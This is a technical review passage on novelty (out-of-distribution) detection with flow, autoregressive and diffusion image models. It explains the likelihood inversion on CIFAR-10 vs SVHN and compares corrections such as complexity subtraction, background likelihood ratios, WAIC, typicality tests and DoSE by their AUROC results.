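# Diffusion novelty detectors compared with corrected flow and autoregressive detectors

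## What is a novelty detector, and how are two of them compared?

A novelty detector is a program that gives each input a number, the novelty score, which should be high when the input is unlike the detector's training data. Researchers more often call it an out-of-distribution detector. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Whoever deploys the detector picks a threshold and treats inputs that score above it as unfamiliar.

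Novelty detectors are mainly used to let a system decline to answer when an input is unfamiliar. An image classifier with ten classes returns one of the ten for any picture, often with high confidence. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) describes a remedy that Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994, which is to fit a second model to the density of the training inputs and refuse to predict wherever that density is low. Unfamiliar inputs can outnumber familiar ones. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019), which deals with identifying bacteria from DNA, cites estimates that 60 to 80 percent of sequences belong to bacteria that are still unknown.

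One could instead train a classifier on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but that requires knowing beforehand what the unfamiliar ones will look like. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) calls this a severe flaw when anomalies are rare or designed by an adversary. Much of the work on generative models therefore uses an unsupervised setting, which *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) defines as having only unlabelled in-distribution data available.

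The detectors compared here are built on flows, autoregressive models or diffusion models. Flows and autoregressive models were used first because they give an exact likelihood for each image, and a low likelihood seemed directly usable as a sign of novelty. Diffusion models are newer, and most recent detectors built on them use a quantity other than likelihood.

### What each model computes for one image

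A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers. A flow is an invertible network $f$ that turns this list $x$ into another list $z = f(x)$ of the same length. Training pushes the $z$ of ordinary images towards a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The likelihood then follows from the change-of-variables rule:

$$\log p(x) = \log p(z) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

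The first term is the density of $z$ under the Gaussian. The second accounts for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes space around $x$; without it, a network could raise every likelihood by squashing all images towards the centre. Computing the determinant of a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix for every image would be slow, so Glow, the standard flow in this literature, uses coupling layers, which copy half of the numbers unchanged and use them to compute a scale and a shift for the other half. The log-determinant of such a layer is the sum of its log-scales.

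An autoregressive model goes through the image in a fixed order and predicts each value from the ones before it. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole image, or in logarithms

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{d} \log p(x_d \mid x_1,\dots,x_{d-1}).$$

PixelCNN++, the usual choice, predicts a mixture of bell-shaped curves over the possible values of a pixel. A pixel adds a lot to the likelihood when the prediction is accurate (the curve is centered near the true value) and confident (the curve is narrow).

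The obvious novelty score for both families is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), where a lower value means a more likely image. Papers usually divide it by the number of values in the image and report it in bits per dimension.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training takes a clean image $x$, mixes in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon$, and asks a network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ to guess the noise. The level $t$ runs from almost clean to almost pure noise. Guessing the noise is equivalent to guessing the clean image, so the same network gives a denoised estimate $D_\theta(x_t, t)$. The most direct novelty score is the average denoising error over noise levels and noise draws, which Javid and colleagues write, in slightly different notation, as

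$$s(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\|D_\theta(\alpha_t x + \sigma_t\epsilon,\ t) - x\big\|^2 .$$

The hope is that a network that has practised only on ID images will repair them better than it repairs anything else.

Two other quantities come out of the same network. One is a stand-in for the likelihood, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

$$\log p_\theta(x) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p_\theta(x, x_1,\dots,x_T) - \log q(x_1,\dots,x_T \mid x)\big]$$

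Here $q$ is the process that adds noise in $T$ steps and $p_\theta$ is the model's process for removing it. Apart from terms at the two ends of the noise scale, the negative of this bound works out to a weighted sum of denoising errors, so a diffusion model's NLL and its plain denoising error are close relatives that weight the noise levels differently. The other quantity is the score function, the direction in which the density of noised data rises fastest:

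$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t) \approx -\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)/\sigma_t$$

The score function is easy to confuse with a novelty score. The score function is a vector with as many entries as the image, and a detector has to reduce it to a single number to get a novelty score.

The families also differ in how much computation they need, usually measured as the number of function evaluations (NFE), or network passes, needed to score one input. A flow needs one pass. PixelCNN++ also needs one, because the whole image is already known at test time and the network can compute all the conditional probabilities together. A diffusion model needs a pass for each noise draw at each noise level. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) gives a figure of 1,000 evaluations per image for the ELBO.

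### House numbers more likely than the training data

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and SVHN is a collection of house numbers cropped from street photographs. Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and then measured the likelihood it assigned to images from both. Held-out CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and SVHN images averaged 2.389. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so on average the model assigned a higher likelihood to the house numbers than to images of the kind it was trained on. Over 3,072 dimensions, the gap of about one bit per dimension adds up to some 3,300 bits per image. The same thing happened with grey-scale images. A Glow trained on FashionMNIST, which shows items of clothing, averaged 2.958 bits per dimension on held-out clothing and 1.833 on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

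They ruled out several simple explanations. Histograms showed that the whole SVHN distribution had shifted, so a few odd images did not cause the gap. The gap was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows left it almost unchanged. It also appeared in only one direction, since a Glow trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10.

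Choi and colleagues independently reported the CIFAR-10 and SVHN result for Glow. Among autoregressive models, Nalisnick's group found it in an earlier relative of PixelCNN++. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) reports it in PixelCNN++ itself, with 2.21 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 test images and 1.19 for SVHN. Images of a single colour came to 0.25, the most likely of any images tested. *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) separates prediction error from confidence in the PixelCNN++ result, and reports that the model trained on CIFAR-10 predicted SVHN pixels with smaller errors and more confidence than CIFAR-10 pixels.

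Sampling from such a model does not produce house numbers, however. *Kullback-Leibler Divergence-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Flow-Based Generative Models* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2020) starts from this puzzle. In high dimensions, a model can assign high likelihood to images that it almost never generates. Choi and colleagues give the example of a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions. Its density is highest at the origin, yet nearly all its samples fall in a thin shell about 28 (the square root of 784) from the origin.

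The proposed causes overlap. Serrà and colleagues attribute the inversion to image complexity, since simple images get high likelihoods whatever they show. Ren and colleagues attribute it to background statistics that outweigh the part of the image that carries its meaning. Nalisnick and colleagues first pointed to variance, because SVHN has roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but a smaller spread. A year later, in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), they pointed to the mismatch between where a model's density is high and where its samples fall. In support of the variance account, Zhang and colleagues found that doubling the contrast of SVHN images made their likelihoods coincide with those of CIFAR-10. The cause is still unsettled. In *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, Osada, Takahashi and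 Nishide (2024) found cases where the complexity correction fails and others where a typicality test fails. Still, corrections exist for flows and autoregressive models, and diffusion likelihoods can need them too, since Heng and colleagues saw the same inversion in the ELBO.

### Dataset pairs and the AUROC

The standard test uses two datasets. An experimenter trains a model on the first, scores images from both, and checks how well the scores separate the two. "CIFAR-10 vs SVHN" means that CIFAR-10 is ID and SVHN is OOD. Swapping the names gives a different task, often with a very different result. Nearly all the pairs come from a handful of public datasets. The sizes below are from Serrà and colleagues.

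| Dataset | What the images show | Original size in pixels | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles, 10 classes | 32 × 32 | 60,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | animals, plants, objects and scenes, 100 classes | 32 × 32 | 60,000 |
| SVHN | house numbers | 32 × 32 | 99,289 |
| CelebA | faces of celebrities | 178 × 218 | 182,732 |
| TinyImageNet | everyday objects and animals, 200 classes | 64 × 64 | 100,000 |
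| FashionMNIST | clothing, in grey | 28 × 28 | 70,000 |
| MNIST | handwritten digits, in grey | 28 × 28 | 70,000 |

Textures, a dataset of close-up surface patterns, usually serves only as OOD data. A model accepts images of only one size, so experimenters must first resize any others.

The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of OOD images caught against the share of ID images wrongly flagged as the threshold changes. The area under it is the probability that a random OOD image gets a higher novelty score than a random ID image, with ties counting as half. One can calculate it by comparing every OOD score with every ID score.

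Suppose three ID images have NLLs of 3.1, 3.4 and 3.9 bits per dimension, and three OOD images have NLLs of 3.2, 4.5 and 5.0. The OOD image at 3.2 has a higher NLL than one ID image, and the other two OOD images have higher NLLs than all three. The OOD image therefore has the higher NLL in seven of the nine ID-OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. A threshold of 4.0 detects two of the three OOD images with no false alarms. Detecting the third requires a threshold just below 3.2, which also flags two of the three ID images. The AUROC summarizes this trade-off over all thresholds, so it doesn't show which one to use.

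If the ID images stay the same but a different OOD set has scores of 2.2, 2.5 and 3.2, an OOD image has the higher score in only one of the nine comparisons, so the AUROC is 1/9, or 0.11. This is an inverted ranking. The scores separate the two groups fairly well but in the wrong direction, and a threshold of 4.0 detects none of the OOD images. Real models also produce inverted rankings. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, Serrà and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.083 for the raw NLL of both Glow and PixelCNN++. This means that if one image is drawn from each set, the SVHN house number will look more familiar to the model about eleven times out of twelve.

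Reversing the score would raise 0.083 to 0.917, but it would also lower the same Glow's results from 1.000 to 0.000 on images of random noise and from 0.621 to 0.379 on CelebA. Without OOD examples, nobody can know whether to reverse the score for the next unfamiliar input. An inverted ranking is therefore worse in practice than one at chance (0.5), even though it contains more information.

### Far and near shifts

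SVHN is a far shift from CIFAR-10 because it shows house numbers rather than animals and vehicles. CIFAR-100 is a near shift because it has the same format and similar photographs, though mostly of different subjects. Heng and colleagues define near tasks as those where the ID and OOD images are semantically similar. They add that these tasks are not a standard evaluation for generative detectors and that most methods do poorly on them. Javid and colleagues also count pairs with TinyImageNet as near.

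Raw likelihood fails differently on near and far novelty. On CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, Serrà's group got 0.582 with Glow and 0.526 with PixelCNN++, so the scores barely distinguish the datasets in either direction. Images that look "far" apart to a person may still be hard for a detector to separate.

The labels in near pairs are also doubtful. Ren and colleagues call an input OOD when its class is not among the training classes. Serrà and colleagues point out that, by this standard, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are not entirely OOD for a CIFAR-10 model, because some of their animal and vehicle classes overlap with CIFAR-10's. The overlap lowers the best attainable AUROC. If a tenth of the supposed OOD images were indistinguishable from ID ones, a detector would rank them correctly against ID images only half the time, and its AUROC would be 0.95 even if it ranked all the others perfectly.

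Two detectors can be compared by their AUROCs on each pair of ID and OOD datasets or by their average AUROCs over many pairs, which most papers use as their headline figure. Averages from different papers can cover different pairs. Javid and colleagues and Heng and colleagues both average over twelve tasks, but only nine are the same. The other three use CIFAR-100 as the ID set in the DUO benchmark and Textures as the OOD set in Heng's. A detector that does well on Textures but badly when trained on CIFAR-100 would therefore have a higher average on Heng's benchmark than on DUO.

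## How were flow and autoregressive likelihoods corrected for novelty detection?

An image's NLL depends on other things besides novelty, including how simple the image is. Serrà and colleagues correct for simplicity by subtracting the image's compressed file size from its NLL. Other corrections subtract the NLL of a second model, penalise disagreement among several models, or flag images with unusually high likelihoods as novel, as well as those with low ones.

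### Complexity correction

Serrà and colleagues tested the link between simplicity and likelihood on images of random noise. They averaged the noise over blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels a side and enlarged the result to the original size, so the largest blocks produced a single flat colour. None of the images depicted anything, but their likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose steadily with block size.

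They measured an image's complexity by compressing it with a lossless format such as PNG and counting the bits. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between this compressed length and the log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96, depending on the model and the compressor. Used alone as a novelty score, compressed length got an AUROC of 0.077 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, about as bad as the 0.083 from the deep generative model's NLL.

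The corrected score is

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x),$$

where $L(x)$ is the compressed length and both terms are in bits per dimension. The subtraction has a probabilistic reading. A code that spends $L$ bits in total on an image corresponds to a model that gives the image probability $2^{-L}$, so $S$ is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio between the compressor and the trained model. The compressor is a generalist. The trained model is a specialist, which should need fewer bits than the generalist on ID images and lose this advantage elsewhere.

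Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trained on CIFAR-10 scores a photograph of a frog and a house number from SVHN. The frog has an NLL of 3.4 bits per dimension and compresses to 4.1, so its corrected score is −0.7. The house number, which is smoother, has an NLL of 2.4 and compresses to 2.2, so its corrected score is 0.2. The NLL makes the house number look more familiar than the frog by 1 bit per dimension, while the corrected score makes it look more novel by 0.9. The house number's smoothness also made it easier to compress, and training on frogs and ships gave the model no advantage over the compressor on that image.

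Serrà and colleagues suggest flagging every image with a score above zero, or using a high quantile of the training scores as the threshold. Their own experiments only rank images. These are their AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, with three compressors:

| OOD set | Glow, raw NLL | Glow, PNG | Glow, JPEG2000 | Glow, FLIF | PixelCNN++, raw NLL | PixelCNN++, PNG | PixelCNN++, JPEG2000 | PixelCNN++, FLIF |
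|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.787 | 0.965 | 0.929 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.756 | 0.640 | 0.776 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.710 | 0.875 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.657 | 0.735 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.683 | 0.757 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.583 | 0.514 | 0.535 |

The inversion on SVHN disappears in every case. The other results depend a good deal on the compressor. On FashionMNIST vs MNIST, Glow's corrected score was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 (chance) with JPEG2000. The paper calls the score parameter-free, but it still requires choosing a compressor. Choosing the one that makes the smallest file would nearly always select FLIF, but JPEG2000 beat FLIF on SVHN and TinyImageNet with both models.

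The paper also reports that larger Glow models did better, with 0.765, 0.783 and 0.950 on SVHN for three model sizes. This trend is doubtful because the paper labels all three figures as PNG results, but its comparison of compressors gives the largest Glow 0.787 with PNG and 0.950 with FLIF. If that comparison is right, size made almost no difference.

Another caution is that the ID scores come from the training images. Held-out CIFAR-10 photographs should be indistinguishable from these, but Glow's corrected score separated the two with an AUROC of 0.618. Some of the 0.736 AUROC on CIFAR-100 therefore probably reflects the difference between images the model had trained on and images it hadn't.

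The correction can also be too strong. Serrà and colleagues expected it to catch complex unfamiliar images as well as simple ones, because a general compressor should predict them better than a model trained on something else. Osada and colleagues tried it with SVHN as the ID set, where the raw likelihood does not invert, and got an AUROC of 0.081 on CIFAR-10. The flow trained on house numbers usually saved more bits over the compressor on photographs than on house numbers. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* reports an AUROC of 0.39 on TinyImageNet vs CIFAR-10 with an autoregressive model. In the same paper, the score could not separate ID from OOD images at all on one synthetic set where the OOD images were slightly more complex.

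### Likelihood ratio with a background model

Ren and colleagues developed a related correction while studying DNA. They trained an autoregressive network on sequences of 250 letters from 10 known classes of bacteria and tested it on 60 classes that biologists discovered later. The raw likelihood reached an AUROC of only 0.626. They attributed much of this poor performance to GC-content, the percentage of letters in a sequence that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5 to 75 percent across bacteria. The likelihood followed GC-content closely, so a sequence from an unknown bacterium could get a high likelihood just by having the right proportion of G and C. They found a similar effect in images, where the log-likelihood from a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST had a correlation of 0.85 with the proportion of black pixels.

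Their remedy assumes that an input $x$ consists of a background part $x_B$ and a semantic part $x_S$, generated independently. With $p_\theta$ as the ID model and $p_{\theta_0}$ as a model of background statistics, the likelihood ratio is

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)} = \log\frac{p_\theta(x_B)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_B)} + \log\frac{p_\theta(x_S)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_S)}.$$

If both models predict the background equally well, the first term on the right is close to zero and only the semantic term is left. Nobody has to mark which pixels are background, because their contributions cancel in the sum. A low ratio indicates a novel input, so the novelty score is the negative of the ratio.

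The background model has the same architecture as the ID model but trains on damaged data, in which each letter or pixel has probability $\mu$ of being replaced with a different value. The damage should destroy shapes and genetic motifs but leave enough intact for the network to learn the general statistics. Values of $\mu$ between 0.1 and 0.2 worked for most experiments, and the researchers tuned $\mu$ on OOD data other than the test set. They could also add an L2 penalty, which keeps the network's weights small and discourages memorisation.

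With PixelCNN++, the mean AUROC on FashionMNIST vs MNIST rose from 0.089 to 0.973 with mutations alone and to 0.994 when the penalty was added. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN it rose from 0.095 to 0.931, with a standard error of 0.032 over ten training runs. On DNA it rose less, from 0.626 to 0.755, but still exceeded the 0.695 of an ensemble of 20 classifiers. The ratio also did better on bacteria genetically distant from the training classes, so the difference between far and near shifts is not limited to images.

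Ren and colleagues found evidence that the ratio does more than detect inputs resembling mutation noise. They trained an ordinary classifier to tell clean FashionMNIST images from mutated ones and used it as a novelty detector. It scored 0.455 on MNIST, slightly worse than chance.

The background terms cancel in the ratio only if the two models fit the background equally well, and nothing in the training forces them to. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applied the ratio to Glow and got 0.064 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, the same as the raw likelihood. They suspect that only autoregressive models split the likelihood into background and semantic parts explicitly enough for the method to work.

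The background model does not have to be trained on mutated data. The complexity correction is also a likelihood ratio, with a compressor as the background model. Robin Schirrmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions and Features*, used a flow trained on a broad collection of natural images. In the comparison by Osada and colleagues, this was the only earlier correction to exceed 0.60 on every pair, but it requires a large outside dataset and so falls outside the unsupervised setting. Mingtian Zhang, Andi Zhang and Steven McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, used a local autoregressive model, which predicts each pixel only from its close neighbours. Edges and textures look similar in most photographs, so dividing by the local model's likelihood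 leaves the longer-range structure that distinguishes datasets.

### WAIC

Choi and colleagues started from the possibility that the likelihoods themselves are wrong. Far from its training data, a network extrapolates, and the result may depend on accidents such as the initial weights. Several networks trained on the same images should then agree about familiar inputs and disagree about unfamiliar ones. Their score is the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion, or WAIC:

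$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

In Bayesian statistics, $\theta$ would range over all parameter settings that fit the data, weighted by their posterior probability. Sampling from that distribution is impractical for a large network, so the researchers trained five Glows from different initial weights and took the mean and variance across the five models. An input with a low WAIC is treated as novel.

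On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, a single Glow model got an AUROC of 0.075 and WAIC got 1.000. On CelebA, the single model got 0.756 and WAIC got 0.997. The experiments on grey-scale images used variational autoencoders (VAEs), which encode an image as a short list of numbers and reconstruct it from that list. WAIC raised the AUROC on FashionMNIST vs MNIST from 0.423 to 0.766. It barely improved the detection of fraudulent credit-card transactions, with 0.947 against 0.946 for a single model.

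The same paper argues that WAIC should fail. For an ensemble of Gaussians fitted to samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian, WAIC, like the likelihood, was highest at the centre, where samples almost never fall. Glow maps SVHN images closer to the centre of its latent space than CIFAR-10 images, so WAIC should rate them as familiar. The paper suggests that WAIC worked anyway because the distance from the centre varied more across the five Glows for SVHN images than for CIFAR-10 images, and the variance term captured this difference.

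This may not happen reliably. Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the SVHN result with five Glows of their own, even after trying the original paper's optimiser and stopping rule, and Morningstar and colleagues measured only 0.143. WAIC also depends on the units of the log-likelihood. Dividing each log-likelihood by 3,072, to express it per dimension, divides the mean by 3,072 but the variance by 3,072 squared. The variance penalty then almost vanishes, so WAIC can rank images differently even though their ranking by likelihood stays the same.

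### Typicality test

If ID images rarely have the highest likelihoods, an unusually high likelihood should count as evidence of novelty. Nalisnick and colleagues turned this into a test with two sides. It uses the typical set, which contains the inputs whose NLL is close to the average NLL of samples from the distribution. That average is the entropy. For a batch of $M$ inputs, the test computes

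$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m)\ -\ \hat H\ \right|$$

and calls the whole batch OOD if $\hat\epsilon$ exceeds a threshold. The estimate $\hat H$ of the entropy is the average NLL of the training images. Images sampled from the model would seem the more natural choice, but their likelihoods were too spread out. With that estimate, a Glow trained on FashionMNIST detected no batches of NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces, even at 25 images per batch. With the training average it detected all of them.

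To set the threshold, the researchers used only held-out ID images. They drew 50 random batches of size $M$ from 5,000 such images, computed $\hat\epsilon$ for each batch, and took the 99th percentile.

They report the share of batches detected instead of AUROCs. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test detected 42 percent of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten, and raised false alarms on 1 percent of CIFAR-10 batches. A standard t-test for a difference in mean likelihood detected 44 percent of the two-image batches, so the resampling procedure adds little here. The test detected only about 20 percent of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. The researchers explained this by calling CIFAR-10 a subset of CIFAR-100, but Morningstar and colleagues point out that the class labels of the two do not overlap.

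Larger batches help because single images vary widely in NLL, and averaging shrinks the variation. Morningstar and colleagues express this as a bound. If $p$ is the true ID distribution and $q$ the model, the probability that a batch of $M$ ID inputs has an average NLL more than $\epsilon$ away from the entropy of $p$ satisfies

$$P(\text{outside})\,\epsilon^2 \ \le\ \mathrm{KL}[p,q]^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\mathrm{Var}_p[\log q(X)].$$

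The first term on the right measures how far the model is from the true distribution, and maximum-likelihood training reduces it. The second is the variance of the log-likelihood over ID inputs, which ordinary training does not directly target. This second term shrinks as the batch grows, so it is largest for a single image.

Most detectors have to judge inputs one at a time, because a deployed system can seldom assume that a whole batch comes from the same source. For a single image, the score becomes $|-\log p(x) - \hat H|$. Morningstar and colleagues used this score with Glow and got 0.870 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, compared with 0.064 for the raw likelihood. Serrà and colleagues got 0.845 with nearly the same score, but on CelebA it lowered their result from 0.621 to 0.458. The two-sided score fails on some cases that the one-sided score handled correctly.

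The test cannot detect OOD images whose likelihoods fall in the same range as those of ID images. Nalisnick and colleagues found two such cases. A PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST assigned NotMNIST images nearly the same distribution of likelihoods as FashionMNIST images, and the test detected 1 percent of NotMNIST batches of 25 images. A Glow trained on CelebA assigned CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images average likelihoods closer to the training average than the average for held-out faces, so no threshold could flag the CIFAR images without also flagging the faces. Other models of the same data showed less overlap, so the test's success depends on the model as well as on the two datasets.

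Wang and colleagues agree that high-density points need not be typical in high dimensions. They reproduced the inversion with a single multivariate Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10 pixels, whose likelihood got an AUROC of 0.02 on SVHN, so the effect does not require a deep network. But they question how far typicality can serve as a test, because the theorems guaranteeing that samples concentrate in a narrow range cover special families, such as log-concave distributions, and natural images do not belong to any of them. A flow could map the images to independent Gaussian values, where typicality could be tested, but the mapping would have to be accurate, which may be much harder to achieve than generating plausible images.

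They also construct an outlier that typicality cannot detect. It is a sequence of $d$ latent values, where $d$ is even. The first two values are the coordinates of a random point on a circle of radius $\sqrt{2}$, and every later value repeats the one two places before it. The squares of the values average exactly 1, so the sequence lies at distance $\sqrt{d}$ from the origin, where Gaussian samples concentrate. However, comparing each value with the one two places earlier reveals the repetition.

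Their own detector, the white-noise test, makes this kind of comparison. It predicts each pixel value from the previous ones, keeps the prediction errors and measures how strongly errors a fixed distance apart correlate. With $\hat\rho_l$ as the correlation at distance $l$, the novelty score is

$$Q = d\sum_{l=1}^{L}\hat\rho_l^{\,2}.$$

For ID images, a good predictor leaves errors without a pattern, so $Q$ stays small. For images, the test uses only distances between pixels in the same column. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, it reached an AUROC of 0.83 with PixelCNN++ as the predictor, compared with 0.69 for a two-sided likelihood test and 0.86 for the complexity correction. A plain linear predictor scored higher than all three, at 0.95. If linear correlations between pixels are enough to separate SVHN from CIFAR-10, a high AUROC on this pair is weak evidence that a detector responds to what the images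 show.

### DoSE

A flow's log-likelihood is the sum of the latent log-density and the log-determinant, and two images can have the same sum but different parts. Morningstar and colleagues found that this explains why the log-likelihoods of CelebA and CIFAR-10 overlap under Glow. When they plotted the two parts against each other, the CIFAR-10 photographs separated clearly from the CelebA faces. The typicality test had failed because it used only the sum.

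Their method, density of states estimation or DoSE, computes several statistics of each image and asks how common those values are among ID images. The name comes from physics, where the density of states counts how many configurations of a system share a given energy. With Glow, the statistics are the log-likelihood, the latent log-density and the log-determinant. With a VAE, there are five:

- the KL divergence between the code distribution for the image and the prior distribution over codes
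- the cross-entropy between those two distributions
- the entropy of the code distribution
- the expected log-likelihood of the reconstruction
- an estimate of the total log-likelihood from 16 sampled codes

The simpler version of DoSE fits a separate density to each statistic with a kernel density estimate, which places a small bell curve $\phi$ of width $h_j$ on the value for every training image $x_i$ and averages the curves. The score adds up the logarithms:

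$$\mathrm{DoSE}(x) = \sum_{j}\log\left[\frac{1}{n h_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi\!\left(\frac{T_j(x)-T_j(x_i)}{h_j}\right)\right]$$

Here $T_j$ is the $j$-th statistic and $n$ is the number of training images. A low total means a novel input. Adding the logarithms treats the statistics as independent, but Glow's three are not, because one is the sum of the other two. The second version drops this assumption by rescaling the statistics to remove their correlations and then fitting a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around the region where the training images lie.

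With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the kernel version of DoSE got 0.973 on SVHN and the SVM version got 0.955. On CelebA they got 0.976 and 0.995, compared with 0.914 for the raw likelihood and 0.848 for the single-image typicality test. With a VAE trained on FashionMNIST, the kernel version got 0.998 on MNIST. DoSE does almost as well as the raw likelihood where the likelihood already works. On SVHN vs CIFAR-10, the kernel version got 0.988 and the likelihood 0.990. DoSE did poorly on near shifts, with 0.569 and 0.571 on CIFAR-100, and could not distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from their mirror images (0.507 and 0.502).

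The theory behind DoSE offers little guidance on choosing statistics. Morningstar and colleagues hoped to choose them using the bound on typicality, but several were indistinguishable by that measure, so they used them all. To test how much a poor choice could hurt detection, they added artificial statistics to the VAE's score on FashionMNIST vs MNIST. Ten thousand statistics of random noise lowered the AUROC by only 1 percent. About 80 statistics designed to make every OOD image look perfectly typical lowered it by the same amount. Using many statistics therefore seems safe, as long as some of them differ between the datasets.

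DoSE is also sensitive to memorisation because it fits its densities to statistics of the training images. If the model has memorised those images, new ID images will look atypical too. Both Glow and the VAEs memorised heavily at first, so the researchers added L2 regularisation to Glow and modified the VAEs' training schedule. They checked the result on a held-out tenth of the training images.

### Complexity and latent density together

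Osada and colleagues set out to explain why OOD images land in a flow's typical set in the first place. They studied the latent form of the typicality test, with the score $\big|\,\|z\| - \sqrt{d}\,\big|$, the distance of the latent vector from the shell where Gaussian samples concentrate. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN the shell has a radius of about 55.4. In their experiments, a flow trained on CIFAR-10 placed held-out CIFAR-10 images near that radius, and SVHN images as well. (The Glows that Choi and colleagues trained placed the images somewhat further in, at average radii between 42 and 54.)

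Their hypothesis is that two effects happen to cancel. An unfamiliar image would normally land outside the shell, but simple images are drawn towards the dense centre of the latent space. SVHN is unfamiliar and simple, and ends up on the shell by coincidence. They express the pull towards the centre as an inequality,

$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{K^2}\,\bigl(1 - P(B)\bigr) \ \le\ c\, e^{C(x)},$$

where $C(x)$ is the compressed length per dimension, $B$ is a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the latent vector, $P(B)$ is the probability of a latent sample falling in it, $K$ limits how much the flow can stretch distances nearby, and $c$ is a constant. When an image is simple, the right side is small, and the left side must be small too. Either $P(B)$ is large, which puts the latent vector in a dense region, or $K$ is large, which leaves room for a larger log-determinant. Both raise the likelihood. The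 inequality is not a theorem about real images. The researchers derived it from experimental observations, and could prove a version of it only for images that follow a simple Gaussian distribution.

The experiments support the account fairly well. In five flow architectures, latent vectors moved towards the centre as the researchers made images simpler. Block-averaged noise is a stronger check, because the images should cross the shell on their way in, which would make the latent typicality test fail only at intermediate complexity. As expected, the test's AUROC fell from 1.00 on unaveraged noise to 0.57 for blocks of 2 pixels and 0.37 for blocks of 4, then recovered to 0.92, 0.96 and 1.00 for blocks of 8, 16 and 32.

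For every training image, Osada and colleagues compute the JPEG2000 compressed length and the latent log-density, then fit a mixture of Gaussians to these pairs. A new image is novel if its pair falls where the mixture has low density. The method closely resembles DoSE, with file size as one of the statistics. It avoids the complexity correction's fixed one-for-one subtraction, so an image can count as novel for being too simple or too complex, or for having the wrong latent density for its complexity. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the method scored 0.915 on SVHN, 0.832 on CelebA and 0.886 on TinyImageNet. With ResFlow, a flow that limits how much each layer can stretch distances, it scored 0.935, 0.999 and 0.935 on the same datasets, but fell below 0.60 on pictures of towers when SVHN was the ID set.

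They also fitted the mixture to PixelCNN++, using its full log-likelihood in place of the latent density, and reported large improvements over the raw likelihood, from 0.834 to 0.953 on SVHN and from 0.144 to 0.757 on CelebA. The raw figures appear to have been computed with the sign of the score reversed, because they are well above chance for SVHN and close to zero for noise in blocks of 2 pixels, the opposite of what other papers find for the NLL. Subtracting them from 1 gives 0.166 for SVHN and 0.856 for CelebA, close to the 0.16 and 0.88 that Wang and colleagues measured with PixelCNN++. If so, the mixture still corrected the failure on SVHN but made detection of CelebA worse.

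## Do the same corrections work on a diffusion model's likelihood?

Most comparisons of diffusion detectors with corrected flows change the model and the novelty score together, so either could explain a difference in AUROC. Applying the flow corrections to a diffusion model's likelihood changes only the model.

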